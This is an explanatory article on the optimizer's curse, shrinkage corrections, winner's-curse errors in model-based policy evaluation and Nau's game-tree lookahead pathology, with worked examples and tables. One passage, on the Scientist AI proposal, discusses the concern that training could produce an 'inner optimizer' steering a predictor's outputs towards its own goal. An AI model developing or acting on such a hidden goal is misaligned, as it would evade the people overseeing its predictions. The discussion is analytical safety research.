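# Searching with an imperfect learned score: the optimizer's curse and lookahead pathology

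## Search, scores and errors

Search, in decision analysis and artificial intelligence, means generating a set of options, scoring each one and acting on the one with the best score. A chess program does this with moves, a firm with investment projects, and a statistician with explanations of a data set. The scores are nearly always estimates, because finding an option's exact value takes too much computation, and estimates contain errors. The optimizer's curse, a result from decision analysis, is that the chosen option's score is expected to exceed its true value, because picking the highest score favours options whose errors happen to be positive. Errors can also cause lookahead pathology, a result from the theory of game trees in which a deeper or larger search leads to worse choices.

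### The evaluator and its error

An evaluator is a function, often a trained neural network, that gives each option a score. The true value is the quantity that the score should match. For option $i$,

$$s_i = v_i + e_i$$

where $s_i$ is the score, $v_i$ the true value and $e_i$ the score error. A positive error means that the evaluator overrates the option. If the errors on each option, taken by itself, average out to zero, the evaluator is unbiased.

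*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) defines "true value" in the usual way, as the value an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. In its example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, a consulting study costs $50,000, while calculating the true value might cost millions. A project with a high true value can still lose money through bad luck, but that loss is not part of the score error, which is only the gap between the limited analysis and the complete one.

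In a game such as chess or Go, the true value of a position is the result of perfect play by both sides. The rules determine this value for every position, but no computer can calculate it for most positions, so programs estimate it with an evaluator.

### Width, depth and back-up rules

A search can grow in width or depth. Search width is the number of candidates the program compares at one choice, and search depth is the number of steps ahead at which it applies the evaluator. When the depth is more than one step, the program also needs a back-up rule, which combines the scores of later positions into a score for an earlier one.

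Minimax is the standard back-up rule for two-player games. Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The evaluator scores the two positions after A at 3 and 9, and the two after B at 4 and 6, where high numbers favour White. Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so minimax backs up the minimum, which is 3 for A and 4 for B. White takes the maximum and plays B. If dice decided what happened next instead of an opponent, a rule that averages the scores would be suitable. That rule gives A a 6 and B a 5, so White would play A.

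Suppose the position scored at 4 is really worth 2 and the other three scores are exact. Then the true minimax value of B is 2 and that of A is 3, so White has played the wrong move. Taking the minimum carried the full two-point error into B's score, whereas averaging would have halved it. A shallower search might even have done better. If the program had looked only one move ahead, and the evaluator had scored the position after A at 3.5 and the position after B at 2.5, White would have played A.

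One tree with hand-picked numbers proves very little, because other numbers would make the deeper search look good. Lookahead pathology means that the average quality of the chosen move, across many trees of a specified kind, falls as search depth rises.

### Hypotheses as options

The options in a search can also be hypotheses, that is, candidate explanations of some data. Here the natural true value comes from Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $D$,

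$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(D \mid h')}$$

The left side is the posterior probability, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. $P(h)$ is the prior probability, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data, and $P(D \mid h)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the data given the hypothesis. The denominator sums over every hypothesis under consideration, so that the posteriors add up to one.

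Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and they turn the denominator into a constant that is the same for every hypothesis:

$$\log P(h \mid D) = \log P(h) + \log P(D \mid h) - \text{constant}$$

The nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down, a 30-bit theory is 1,024 times less probable than a 20-bit theory before any data, a difference of 6.9 nats. If the longer theory fits the data better by 8 nats, it ends up ahead by 1.1 nats, which makes it about three times as probable as the shorter one. An evaluator that overrates the fit of the shorter theory by 2 nats would reverse that ranking.

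Exact posteriors are usually impractical to compute because the sum in the denominator has far too many terms, and the likelihood often contains another such sum. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of wet grass. The probability of wet grass given rain is easy to state, but finding the probability of rain given wet grass requires adding up all the other ways grass gets wet, such as sleet or a sprinkler.

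A neural network can get around this by learning to propose candidate hypotheses and estimate how probable each one is. Most of the computation then happens once, during training, and each later question takes little. To rank the candidates, the network only has to produce a plausibility score that approximates the log posterior probability up to an additive constant, since the constant doesn't affect the ranking. Like any evaluator, the network has a score error, measured here in nats.

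There is also good reason to search widely, because each extra candidate is another chance to find a better theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to a nearly blind person using an altimeter to find all the mountains in the world. The altimeter gives only the height of the spot underfoot. Skill and analogy help the person guess where to go next, but only visiting every spot would rule out a higher mountain. However, a wider search is also more likely to find a theory that the evaluator overrates.

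Even a perfect plausibility score can favour a false hypothesis, because the exact posterior can do so when there is little data or the prior is bad. More data would reduce that kind of uncertainty. Score error comes instead from too little computation, and the 2025 paper calls the resulting uncertainty "computational uncertainty".

### The proposal that raises the question

The wet grass and altimeter examples come from a proposal by Bengio and colleagues for Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. Its world model generates causal theories of the data and weights them by approximate posterior probability. Its inference machine is a neural network that answers questions by approximating the weighted average of the theories' predictions. For training, they suggest methods such as GFlowNets, which teach a network to sample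 objects in proportion to an unnormalized score, here the prior times the likelihood. The likelihood is often an estimate from the inference machine, so the score that guides the sampling contains errors too. An outside review, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), also describes the system as sampling and weighting candidate theories.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), the latest formal statement, uses the same division of labour under new names. A Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context. It can answer immediately or first call an Explainer, a second trained model that proposes a small set of relevant statements, such as a proof sketch for a conjecture. The Predictor assigns probabilities to the proposed statements, and the system averages over samples of them.

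The optimizer's curse in its plain form concerns picking the highest score, which is different from averaging over samples. But the 2025 paper notes that changing the "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly the sampling favours high scores, can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer. It also compares the extra computation used when answering a question to the tree search of the Go program AlphaGo.

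A network might also learn to search internally without being designed to, comparing candidate hypotheses within its layers and keeping the one with the highest plausibility score. It has not been established that networks of this kind do this. The closest idea in the 2026 paper is the "inner optimizer", an optimizing process that training might produce inside the Predictor's weights. Bengio and colleagues first treat it as an objection, replying that sustained harm would require a rare, coordinated pattern of errors, and later as a remaining concern. They worry about an optimizer that steers outputs towards some goal. A search for the most plausible hypothesis need not have any further goal, but it would still rank its candidates by scores that contain errors.

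### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Writers often run together three different things that can happen when a search relies on an imperfect evaluator:

- the winner's score is too high;
- extra search stops improving the choice;
- extra search makes the choice worse.

The winner's score can be too high without either of the other two. In a simple example, the true values of the options follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator adds an independent error drawn from the same curve. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of a high score is real and half is error. The table gives the average result as the search widens, next to a second case in which every option is worth exactly zero and only the errors vary. Ben-Haim reproduces the figures for the second case from Smith and Winkler, and the others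 follow from them by arithmetic.

| Search width | Options differ: winner's score | Options differ: winner's true value | Options all worth 0: winner's score | Options all worth 0: winner's true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.16 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.00 |

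When the options differ, the evaluator overrates the winner by 0.40 at width two and by 1.09 at width ten. Although this error, the optimizer's curse, grows with width, the option chosen at width ten is much better than the one chosen at width two. A forecast of the result should therefore mark the score down, but there is no reason on these numbers to search less if the goal is only to choose an option.

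When all the options are worth zero, a wider search still raises the winner's score, but it neither helps nor harms, because the winner is still worth zero.

Smith and Winkler also worked out intermediate cases, with three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart and errors with a standard deviation of 1. At a distance of 1.0, the evaluator overrates the winner by 0.54 on average, but the search picks the best option 73% of the time, against 33% for a blind guess. The original 2006 article gave the average overestimate as 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction, tracing the low figure to a mistake in their simulation. The correction did not change how often the search picks the best option.

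Extra search does harm only under further conditions, such as when it adds options that are worse and that the evaluator measures badly. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the evaluator scores it at exactly 1. Every other option is worth 0, and the evaluator scores it with an unbiased error whose standard deviation is 3. With one other option, the search keeps the good option 63% of the time, and the average true value of the choice falls from 1 to 0.63. With ten others, it keeps the good option about 1% of the time, even though the evaluator is unbiased.

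Researchers disagree about which of these effects deserves most attention. Decision analysts who follow Smith and Winkler focus mainly on the inflated score and correct it by shrinkage, which moves each score towards a prior mean, and moves noisier scores further. Some game-tree theorists, starting from a theorem by the computer scientist Dana Nau, argue that looking further ahead can itself make the choice worse. Others reply that most real problems don't show this pathology, because they have a structure that the trees in the theorem lack.

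## The view that the winner's score is too high and can be corrected

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post by the user lukeprog, reprints an example from Smith and Winkler. A team of analysts recommends an innovative investment with a large positive expected value. The executive who has to decide can find no fault in the analysis but is still skeptical. Smith and Winkler think she is right to be, even if the analysts are honest and their estimates unbiased. The optimizer's curse applies because the analysts compared several investments and brought her the one with the highest estimate. As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose shrinking the estimates using Bayes' rule, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism".

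Others had noticed parts of this earlier. Smith and Winkler cite a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell in a petroleum journal, on competitive bidding in high-risk situations. When several companies bid for something that would be worth the same to any of them, the highest bidder is often the one that most overestimated its value, which economists call the winner's curse. Brown (1974) discussed an apparent bias in revenue estimates for capital investment projects, and Harrison and March (1984) wrote about "postdecision surprise", the gap between a decision's result and what the decision maker expected. In a 2026 blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman says that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu published a similar analysis in 2007 without knowing of Smith and Winkler's.

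Gelman also writes that a naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions will bring is too optimistic, but that the decisions themselves aren't bad.

### Why unbiased scores still disappoint

The proof is short. Fix the true values of the options, let $b$ be the option that is really best, and let $w$ be the winner, the option with the highest score. Then

$$e_w = s_w - v_w \;\ge\; s_b - v_b = e_b$$

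because $w$ has at least as high a score as $b$, and $b$ has at least as high a true value as $w$. Which option is $b$ depends only on the true values, so it stays the same whatever errors the evaluator happens to make. If the evaluator is unbiased, its error on $b$ averages zero. The winner's error is never smaller than that, so its average can't be below zero, and it is above zero whenever there is some chance that errors put another option ahead of $b$.

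This result doesn't depend on normal distributions, equal noise or independent errors. The scores of the other options can even be biased. An evaluator that underrates every option except the best one will still overrate the winner on average, provided that another option sometimes wins.

The size of the effect does depend on such details. In the earlier table, the disappointment was 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options with bell-curve errors. With thirty options it is about 2, according to a passage from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. So ten times as many options make the disappointment about 2.4 times as large.

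When the options differ in true value, errors are less likely to change the winner, and the disappointment shrinks. The table extends the earlier example of three evenly spaced options to other spacings, measured in standard deviations of the error, and shows the figures Smith and Winkler published in 2006 beside the corrected ones.

| Distance between neighbouring true values | Disappointment, as published | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
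| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction, which Smith and Winkler credit to a query from the consultant Tim Nieman, matters most in the middle of the table. When the options are two standard deviations apart, the disappointment is four times the published figure, even though the search picks the right option 92% of the time. The published figures wrongly suggest that the problem nearly disappears by that distance.

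Averaging over many decisions doesn't remove the effect either. Gelman's example is a decision tree in which chance first determines which of many situations the decision maker is in, and each situation offers a choice between two options. A naive analyst values the tree by taking the higher estimate in each situation and averaging over the situations. If the two options are always equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each higher estimate is too high by 0.56 on average. The average over a thousand situations is also too high by about 0.56, because selection biases all of these estimates upward.

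### Shrinkage

To correct a score, an analyst needs some idea of which true values are common. Suppose that true values follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and that the evaluator adds an independent bell-curve error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the log posterior probability density of a true value $v$, after a score of $s$, is

$$-\frac{(v-m)^2}{2\tau^2} - \frac{(s-v)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

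The first term penalizes values far from the prior mean and the second penalizes values far from the score. The sum is quadratic in $v$, so the posterior is another bell curve, and its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives the mean:

$$\hat v = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(s-m)$$

This is the standard shrinkage formula, whose fraction is the share of the score's distance from the prior mean that the analyst should keep. If true values and errors have equal spread, the fraction is one half, which is why the winner at width ten in the earlier example had a score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. If all the options are worth the same, $\tau$ is zero and the analyst should ignore the score.

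When every option has the same prior and the same amount of noise, shrinkage adjusts all the scores by the same rule and preserves their order, so it improves the forecast without changing the choice. If the noise differs between options, shrinkage can also change the choice.

Suppose a company's projects are worth \$10 million on average, with a standard deviation of \$3 million. A thorough study puts project A at \$14 million, with an error whose standard deviation is \$1 million. A quick estimate puts project B at \$18 million, with an error whose standard deviation is \$6 million. In millions of dollars,

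$$\hat v_A = 10 + \frac{9}{9+1}\times 4 = 13.6 \qquad \hat v_B = 10 + \frac{9}{9+36}\times 8 = 11.6$$

A's posterior mean is \$2 million higher than B's, even though B's score was \$4 million higher. The quick estimate would have had to exceed \$28 million for B to have the higher posterior mean. There is still about a 24% chance that B is really worth more.

Statisticians meet the same problem when researchers look only at statistically significant results. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that these results overestimate the effect by a larger proportion when the study has less power, which is its chance of yielding a significant result. It also shows that when power is below 50%, the usual confidence interval contains the true effect less often than it should. Significant results from low-power studies therefore need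 more shrinking.

### Why correct posterior means survive selection

One reader of lukeprog's post objected that the adjusted scores are also estimates, so choosing the highest one brings back the same problem. This objection would be correct if posterior means were unbiased in the same sense as raw scores.

Let $s$ now stand for the complete list of scores, and let $\hat v_i(s)$ be the expected true value of option $i$ given that list. The chooser takes the option $w$ with the highest $\hat v_i(s)$. Once the scores are known, so is $w$, and its expected true value is $\hat v_w(s)$ by definition. Averaging over all the lists of scores that might have come up gives

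$$E[v_w - \hat v_w(s)] = 0$$

so there is no disappointment on average. In a passage that another reader of the post quotes, Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning". Raw scores are unbiased given the true values, which nobody knows when the choice is made. Posterior means are unbiased given the scores, which the chooser has.

A similar argument shows that choosing by posterior mean can't lower the expected true value. Take any other rule $r$ that uses the same scores, such as picking the highest raw score. Then

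$$E[v_r] = E[\hat v_r(s)] \;\le\; E\big[\max_i \hat v_i(s)\big] = E[v_w]$$

With correct posterior means, a wider search also does not make the choice worse on average, though it may waste computation. A program that scores twenty extra candidates could always ignore them and keep its earlier choice, so the best rule for the longer list does at least as well on average as the best rule for the shorter one.

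Shrinkage would have prevented the harm in the earlier example, where one of ten worthless options, scored with an error standard deviation of 3, almost always beat an exactly scored option worth 1. If the program assumes that the true values of the noisy options have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it multiplies their scores by 0.027, so a noisy option needs a score of about 37 to win. That would take an error of more than twelve standard deviations.

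In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid made the general point, quoted in *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), that a posterior distribution is the same whether the quantity was chosen "in advance or selected in the light of the data". He found the contrast with non-Bayesian statistics somewhat paradoxical, and a very wide prior shows why. As $\tau$ grows, the shrinkage fraction approaches 1 and the posterior means approach the raw scores. Choosing the highest score then leads to disappointment according to the theorem about raw scores, but not according to the theorem about posterior means.

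The contradiction goes away once the spread of the true values comes into the calculation. In the bell-curve model with $n$ options, the expected disappointment from raw scores is

$$c_n\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

where $c_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve, 0.85 for three options. This falls towards zero as $\tau$ grows. If true values really are that far apart, errors hardly ever decide the winner and raw scores need no correction. But an analyst who adopts a very wide prior just to seem neutral, when the options are in fact close together, will be disappointed in full. Dawid's own answer was along these lines: if a non-Bayesian method is unreasonable, so is a Bayesian method that gives similar answers.

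The guarantee also depends on using all the scores, not only the winner's. *Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) works out a case with ten options whose true values share a common component, as the effects of ten related drugs might. The common component accounts for half of the variance in true value, and the errors are independent, with a standard deviation twice that of the true values. In a typical case the winner's score is 3.25. Shrinking that score by itself gives 0.65, but the winner's true value in such cases averages 0.40.

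The other nine scores account for the gap. They carry information about the common component, and because all nine are lower than 3.25, they are evidence that it is lower than the winner's score alone would suggest. An analyst who conditions on all ten scores already takes this into account and needs no separate correction for selection. If the errors have a common component and the true values don't, shrinking the winner's score without using the others makes it too low. A neural network may well make similar errors on similar options, so shrinking its scores one at a time could leave them too high or too low.

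Selection also matters when the analyst sees only the successful results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two situations at a technology company. In the first, the company tests many different product changes and launches the ones that score well. The ordinary posterior for each launched change is correct. In the second, the company tests a single change many times and estimates its effect from only the tests that passed. The analyst must then model the selection, because the failed tests would have counted against the change. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes the same contrast in work by Mandel and Rinott, who estimated a probability of success from experiments with at least two successes. Selection affected the answer when the probability was the same in every experiment, but not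 when each experiment drew a new one.

### The cure needs the right prior

All of this assumes that the posterior means are correct, which requires a correct prior and error model. The theorem doesn't show how to choose the prior, and another reader of lukeprog's post, who accepted the theorem, said the choice wasn't obvious.

With equal noise and a common prior mean, a wrong prior variance makes the forecast wrong but doesn't change which candidate is chosen. Suppose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, but the analyst believes true values have a standard deviation of 2. The analyst then keeps 80% of each score instead of 50%. At width ten, the forecast for the winner averages 1.74, while its true value averages 1.09.

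When noise is unequal, a wrong prior can also lead to a worse choice. In the two-project example, suppose project values have a standard deviation of \$12 million instead of \$3 million. The correct posterior means are then \$14.0 million for A and \$16.4 million for B. A company that shrinks with the wrong figure still picks A and gives up \$2.4 million in expected value. It would have done better without shrinkage, by picking B for its higher raw score.

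The usual answer is to estimate the prior from data. This often works when there are many comparable scores and the size of the noise is known. A comment on lukeprog's post gives an example where it works. In a game with ten boxes of gold coins, one box is labelled with its exact count, 50. The label on each of the other nine is the true count plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The highest is 60, but each of the nine boxes holds 45 coins.

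A player could have predicted this from the labels. The nine labels have a variance of about 72, of which the dice alone produce about 67. That leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so the player should keep about 7% of each label's distance from the average of 48.6. The estimate for the box marked 60 is then 49.4, which makes the exact box the better choice. Nine numbers are too few to estimate a variance reliably, but a company with records of several hundred past projects could do much better.

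An analyst who knows how large the errors are can use past scores to estimate how widely the true values vary. Past scores are much less useful for checking whether the errors are the kind the formula assumes, which is noise that averages zero for each option. A trained model also makes systematic errors, overrating the same options every time, and recent work shows that these can badly mislead a search.

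### An accurate model that predicts an illusory gain

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines a common practice in management research. Researchers fit a predictive model to past data, use it to find the best decision, and then use the same model, or another like it, to estimate how much that decision will gain. A search of *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 found 55 papers that optimized decisions in this general way. Of these, 53 based the reported gain on a model's predictions, and 35 of those 53 used exactly the same model to choose the decision and to estimate its gain. Many gave no justification, and the most common one given was that the model predicts accurately.

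Bastani and colleagues answer with a very simple example. A treatment has a dose $t$ between 0 and 1. Its true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at no dose to a maximum $y_{\max}$ at dose $t_0$, and then falls in a straight line to 0 at full dose. A researcher has unlimited, noiseless data on doses spread evenly over the range, and fits a line through the origin by least squares. The slope of the line is

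$$\hat\beta = \frac{E[t\,f(t)]}{E[t^2]} = \frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/6}{1/3} = \frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}}{2}$$

where $f(t)$ is the true outcome. Suppose the maximum is 100 and lies at a dose of 0.99. The slope is then 99.5. Because the line rises all the way, the search picks the full dose, with a predicted outcome of 99.5. The true outcome there is 0.

The model would still pass the usual tests. With $\epsilon = 1 - t_0$, its mean squared error is $\epsilon(4-\epsilon)y_{\max}^2/12$, which is about 33 here. The outcomes have a variance of 833, so the model explains 96% of the variation. Moving the peak closer to full dose makes the error arbitrarily small, but the illusory gain stays near 100. Calibration, the agreement between predictions and average outcomes, also looks decent. Over the top tenth of doses, the model predicts an average of 94.5, and the true average is 90.9.

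Researchers often try to prevent the winner's curse by splitting their sample. They choose the decision with a model trained on one half of the data and estimate its value with a model trained on the other half. This works if the errors are random noise, because the second model's error on the chosen option is independent of the choice and averages zero. In the dose example, however, both halves of the data give the same straight line, so the second model also predicts 99.5 at full dose. Fresh data doesn't correct this error, because a straight line fitted to a curve is wrong in the same place in every sample.

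None of this contradicts the theorem about posterior means. A correct posterior mean has to be right on average at each score, including the highest, while the usual tests average over many options at once. In the example, nearly all of the error lies in the last hundredth of the range, which counts for little in a test of average accuracy but is where the search picks its option.

A more flexible model could fit the bend, but flexible models need regularization, a penalty that pulls poorly measured parts of the model towards zero. The paper's second example shows how this can cause the same problem. A resettlement agency has sent almost all refugees to location B and very few to location A. Outcomes depend with strength $b$ on a personal characteristic $x$, which averages zero, and not on location. Since nearly everyone went to B, it is hard to tell from the data whether $x$ has an effect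 everywhere or only at B. Ridge regression, a standard form of regularization, splits the effect evenly between these two possibilities.

The predictions for B remain accurate, but the model predicts that $x$ matters only half as much at A. People with a negative $x$ therefore seem better off at A. The model predicts an average gain of $b/(2\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.2b$, from sending them there, but the real gain is zero. Training again on new data produces the same even split, so splitting the sample doesn't help here either.

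This example is awkward for defenders of shrinkage because ridge regression is a kind of shrinkage. It gives the posterior mean under a bell-curve prior that treats the two effects alike. If effects confined to one location were as common as general ones, an even split would be sensible and the overestimates would cancel out over many problems. In this example location never matters, so the prior is wrong, and the shrinkage itself creates the false gain.

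To see how large the problem might be in practice, Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee placement across 43 locations, using figures modelled on a US programme. In the simulation, no assignment could raise the expected employment rate, yet models trained on 33,000 simulated refugees predicted gains of around 60%. Published studies, which evaluated their methods in the same way, report gains of 22% to 75%. The false gain varied a lot with the type of model, and the ranking of the types changed with the set-up.

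The simulation shows that this way of valuing a policy can produce a large estimated gain whether or not there is a real one. Bastani and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that real refugee matching fails. They sent their critique to the researchers behind two of the matching methods before publishing it. One of those teams, led by Kirk Bansak, responded by developing estimates that rely on observed outcomes instead of a model's predictions.

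### How well recent corrections work

Shrinkage is more likely to work when each option is measured directly. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of a product to randomly chosen users and compares their average behaviour with everyone else's. Random assignment makes the estimate for each version unbiased, and Bastani and colleagues accept that existing corrections are valid in this setting. Their criticism applies to decisions that differ from person to person, where a model has to estimate outcomes nobody observed.

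Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, developed their method for such tests. They estimate the prior variance from past experiments, but they found that a single prior for all experiments shrinks the rare large effects too much. Their "hybrid" method therefore lets the prior variance grow with the score. With a prior mean of zero, it uses

$$\frac{s^2+\tau^2}{4}$$

in place of $\tau^2$. If $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are both 1, a score of 2 shrinks to 1.1, close to the 1.0 that the ordinary formula gives. A score of 10 shrinks only to 9.6, whereas the ordinary formula would cut it to 5.

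They tested the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new users. The raw estimates differed from the repeat results by an average of 1.280 thousandths. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the difference to 1.121, a 12% improvement, and the hybrid method reduced it to 1.012, a 21% improvement. No method could have reached zero, because the repeats contain noise of their own. The figures average over all 167 experiments, so they measure overall accuracy, not just the overestimate of winners.

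These gains are useful but modest. In Mudd and colleagues' simulations, ordinary shrinkage worked best when the prior was correct, and it did worse than the raw estimates when true effects had very heavy tails. The hybrid method did much better with such tails because it shrinks extreme scores less. That makes sense if extreme true effects exist, but it would be a mistake if the evaluator's errors have the heavy tails instead.

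For decisions that differ from person to person, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) had already proposed a different approach in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*. They still use a model to help choose the policy, but they estimate the policy's value from outcomes in a separate dataset, collected under an earlier policy that assigned treatments at random with known probabilities. They give more weight to people whose actual treatment is one the new policy favours. The estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor, but it can be very noisy, because the new policy may agree with the old assignments for only a few people.

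The method therefore looks for policies with gains that the data can confirm. It considers both the expected gain and the expected z-score, which is the gain divided by its standard error. In one of the paper's examples, two people benefit equally from a treatment, but the standard deviation of the outcome is 1 for the first person and 0.1 for the second. Treating both gives an expected z-score of about 2, while a policy that mainly changes the second person's treatment can reach about 10. In simulations, the method found policies with high-confidence improvements where maximizing the predicted gain alone had failed.

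The extra confidence usually means a smaller expected gain. The method also needs measured outcomes for at least some of the treatments that the new policy would choose. Scoring more options with an evaluator doesn't produce measured outcomes, so a search that has only its own scores can't use this kind of check.

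## The view that deeper search can make choices worse

Shrinkage corrects the scores for a single choice. A program that looks several moves ahead makes such a choice at every level of the tree, and the errors from each level carry over into the next. Around 1980, two researchers independently found that these errors can build up so quickly that looking further ahead makes the chosen move worse.

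One of them was Dana Nau, then a doctoral student at Duke University. Chess programs had shown that deeper search led to better play, but Nau knew of no theory that explained why. In his dissertation, *Quality of Decision Versus Depth of Search on Game Trees* (Nau, 1979), he argued that although a deeper search gives more information, the evaluator's estimates are often wrong, and in some trees searching deeper causes the real information to be "lost in errors and noise".

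The other was Don Beal, who worked on computer chess and published an analysis of minimax in 1980. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Beal was surprised to find that in his model the backed-up values were somewhat less reliable than the evaluator's scores. His result is about the accuracy of the values, while Nau's is about the quality of the choice.

### Nau's theorem

Nau's proof uses a family of very regular trees, $G(m,n)$. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980), a short summary of the dissertation, defines them for games without draws, so in every position one of the players can force a win. If the player to move can force a win, $m$ of the available moves keep the win and $n$ lose it. If the player to move is losing, all $m+n$ moves lose. The choice of move therefore matters only in the first kind of position, which Nau calls critical. A player who moves at random in a critical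 position keeps the win with probability $m/(m+n)$.

The evaluator gives each position a whole number from 0 to $r$, and high numbers favour the first player. Nau assumes that its errors are independent and identically distributed, so the chance of each score depends only on which player is really winning, not on the position's depth or the scores of neighbouring positions. For example, an evaluator might give a position that the first player is winning a score of 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the second player is winning, the same probabilities apply in reverse order.

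Let $P$ be the evaluator's list of probabilities, and let $D_{m,n}(P,d)$ be the chance that a minimax search to depth $d$ picks a winning move in a critical position. The theorem is that

$$\lim_{d\to\infty} D_{m,n}(P,d) = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

for almost every $P$ and for all but finitely many values of $m$ and $n$. "Almost every" leaves out some special cases, such as a perfect evaluator. If one move in four wins, a very deep search will pick a winning move about 25% of the time, which is no better than moving at random.

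The trees in the theorem are infinite, but cutting them off at any depth produces finite games. In these games, searching deeper makes the choice increasingly random as long as the search stops before the end. A search that reaches the end uses true values and always chooses correctly.

Nau attributes the effect to ties. As the search gets deeper, all the moves from a critical position are more likely to receive the same backed-up value, in which case the program has to pick one at random.

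### The smallest case, worked through

The simplest tree of this kind has $m=n=1$, and the simplest evaluator has only two outputs, "won" and "lost", which describe the position for the player whose turn it is. In a won position, one move leaves the opponent in a lost position and the other leaves the opponent in a won position. In a lost position, both moves leave the opponent in a won position.

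Let $a$ be the chance that the program labels a won position as lost, and $b$ the chance that it labels a lost position as won. The search goes one level deeper and backs up the values by minimax.

The program will call a won position lost only if both moves seem to leave the opponent winning. One of them really leaves the opponent lost, and the program gets this wrong with probability $b$. The other really leaves the opponent winning, and the program gets this right with probability $1-a$. Since the errors are independent,

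$$a' = b(1-a)$$

The program will call a lost position won if at least one of the two moves seems to leave the opponent lost. Both really leave the opponent winning, and the program sees this correctly for both with probability $(1-a)^2$, so

$$b' = 1-(1-a)^2$$

The chance of a correct choice follows from the same two numbers. In a won position, the program labels the two positions it could move to and prefers the one that it calls lost for the opponent. With probability $(1-a)(1-b)$ both labels are right and it chooses correctly. If exactly one label is wrong, the two moves look the same and a coin toss is right half the time. If both are wrong, it chooses the losing move. The total is

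$$(1-a)(1-b) + \tfrac12\big[a(1-b)+b(1-a)\big] = 1-\frac{a+b}{2}$$

Suppose the evaluator is wrong about 10% of positions of each kind. Without further search, the program chooses correctly 90% of the time. After one further level, $a$ is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ and $b$ is $1-0.9^2 = 0.19$. After two, $a$ is $0.19 \times 0.91 = 0.1729$ and $b$ is $1-0.91^2 = 0.1719$. The table continues the calculation.

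| Further levels | $a$ | $b$ | Chance that the two moves look the same | Chance of a correct choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.190 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.173 | 0.172 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.271 | 0.264 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.378 | 0.348 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.584 | 0.361 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.948 | 0.051 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The last row shows the ties that Nau describes. After sixteen further levels, the program labels about 95% of positions lost, whether they are actually won or lost. After fifteen, it labels about 97% of them won, so by this point the label depends almost entirely on whether the depth is odd or even.

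The errors cancel only a little, even though the maximum favours scores that are too high and the minimum favours scores that are too low. In the second row, $a$ falls from 0.10 to 0.09, but $b$ nearly doubles, and $b$ becomes the new $a$ at the next level. When the errors are small, $a'$ is about $b$ and $b'$ is about $2a$, so both errors roughly double every two levels.

A better evaluator therefore only delays the problem. If the evaluator is wrong about one position in a thousand, the backed-up values are wrong about 11% of the time after fourteen levels. For deeper search not to increase the error, the evaluator's error rate would have to halve with every two levels of depth. Nau's assumption of identically distributed errors rules this out, because it makes the evaluator equally accurate everywhere.

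### Less regular games

Few games resemble $G(m,n)$, so Nau looked for the effect under weaker assumptions. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) proves a more general theorem that allows any pattern of won and lost positions and doesn't require the errors to be fully independent.

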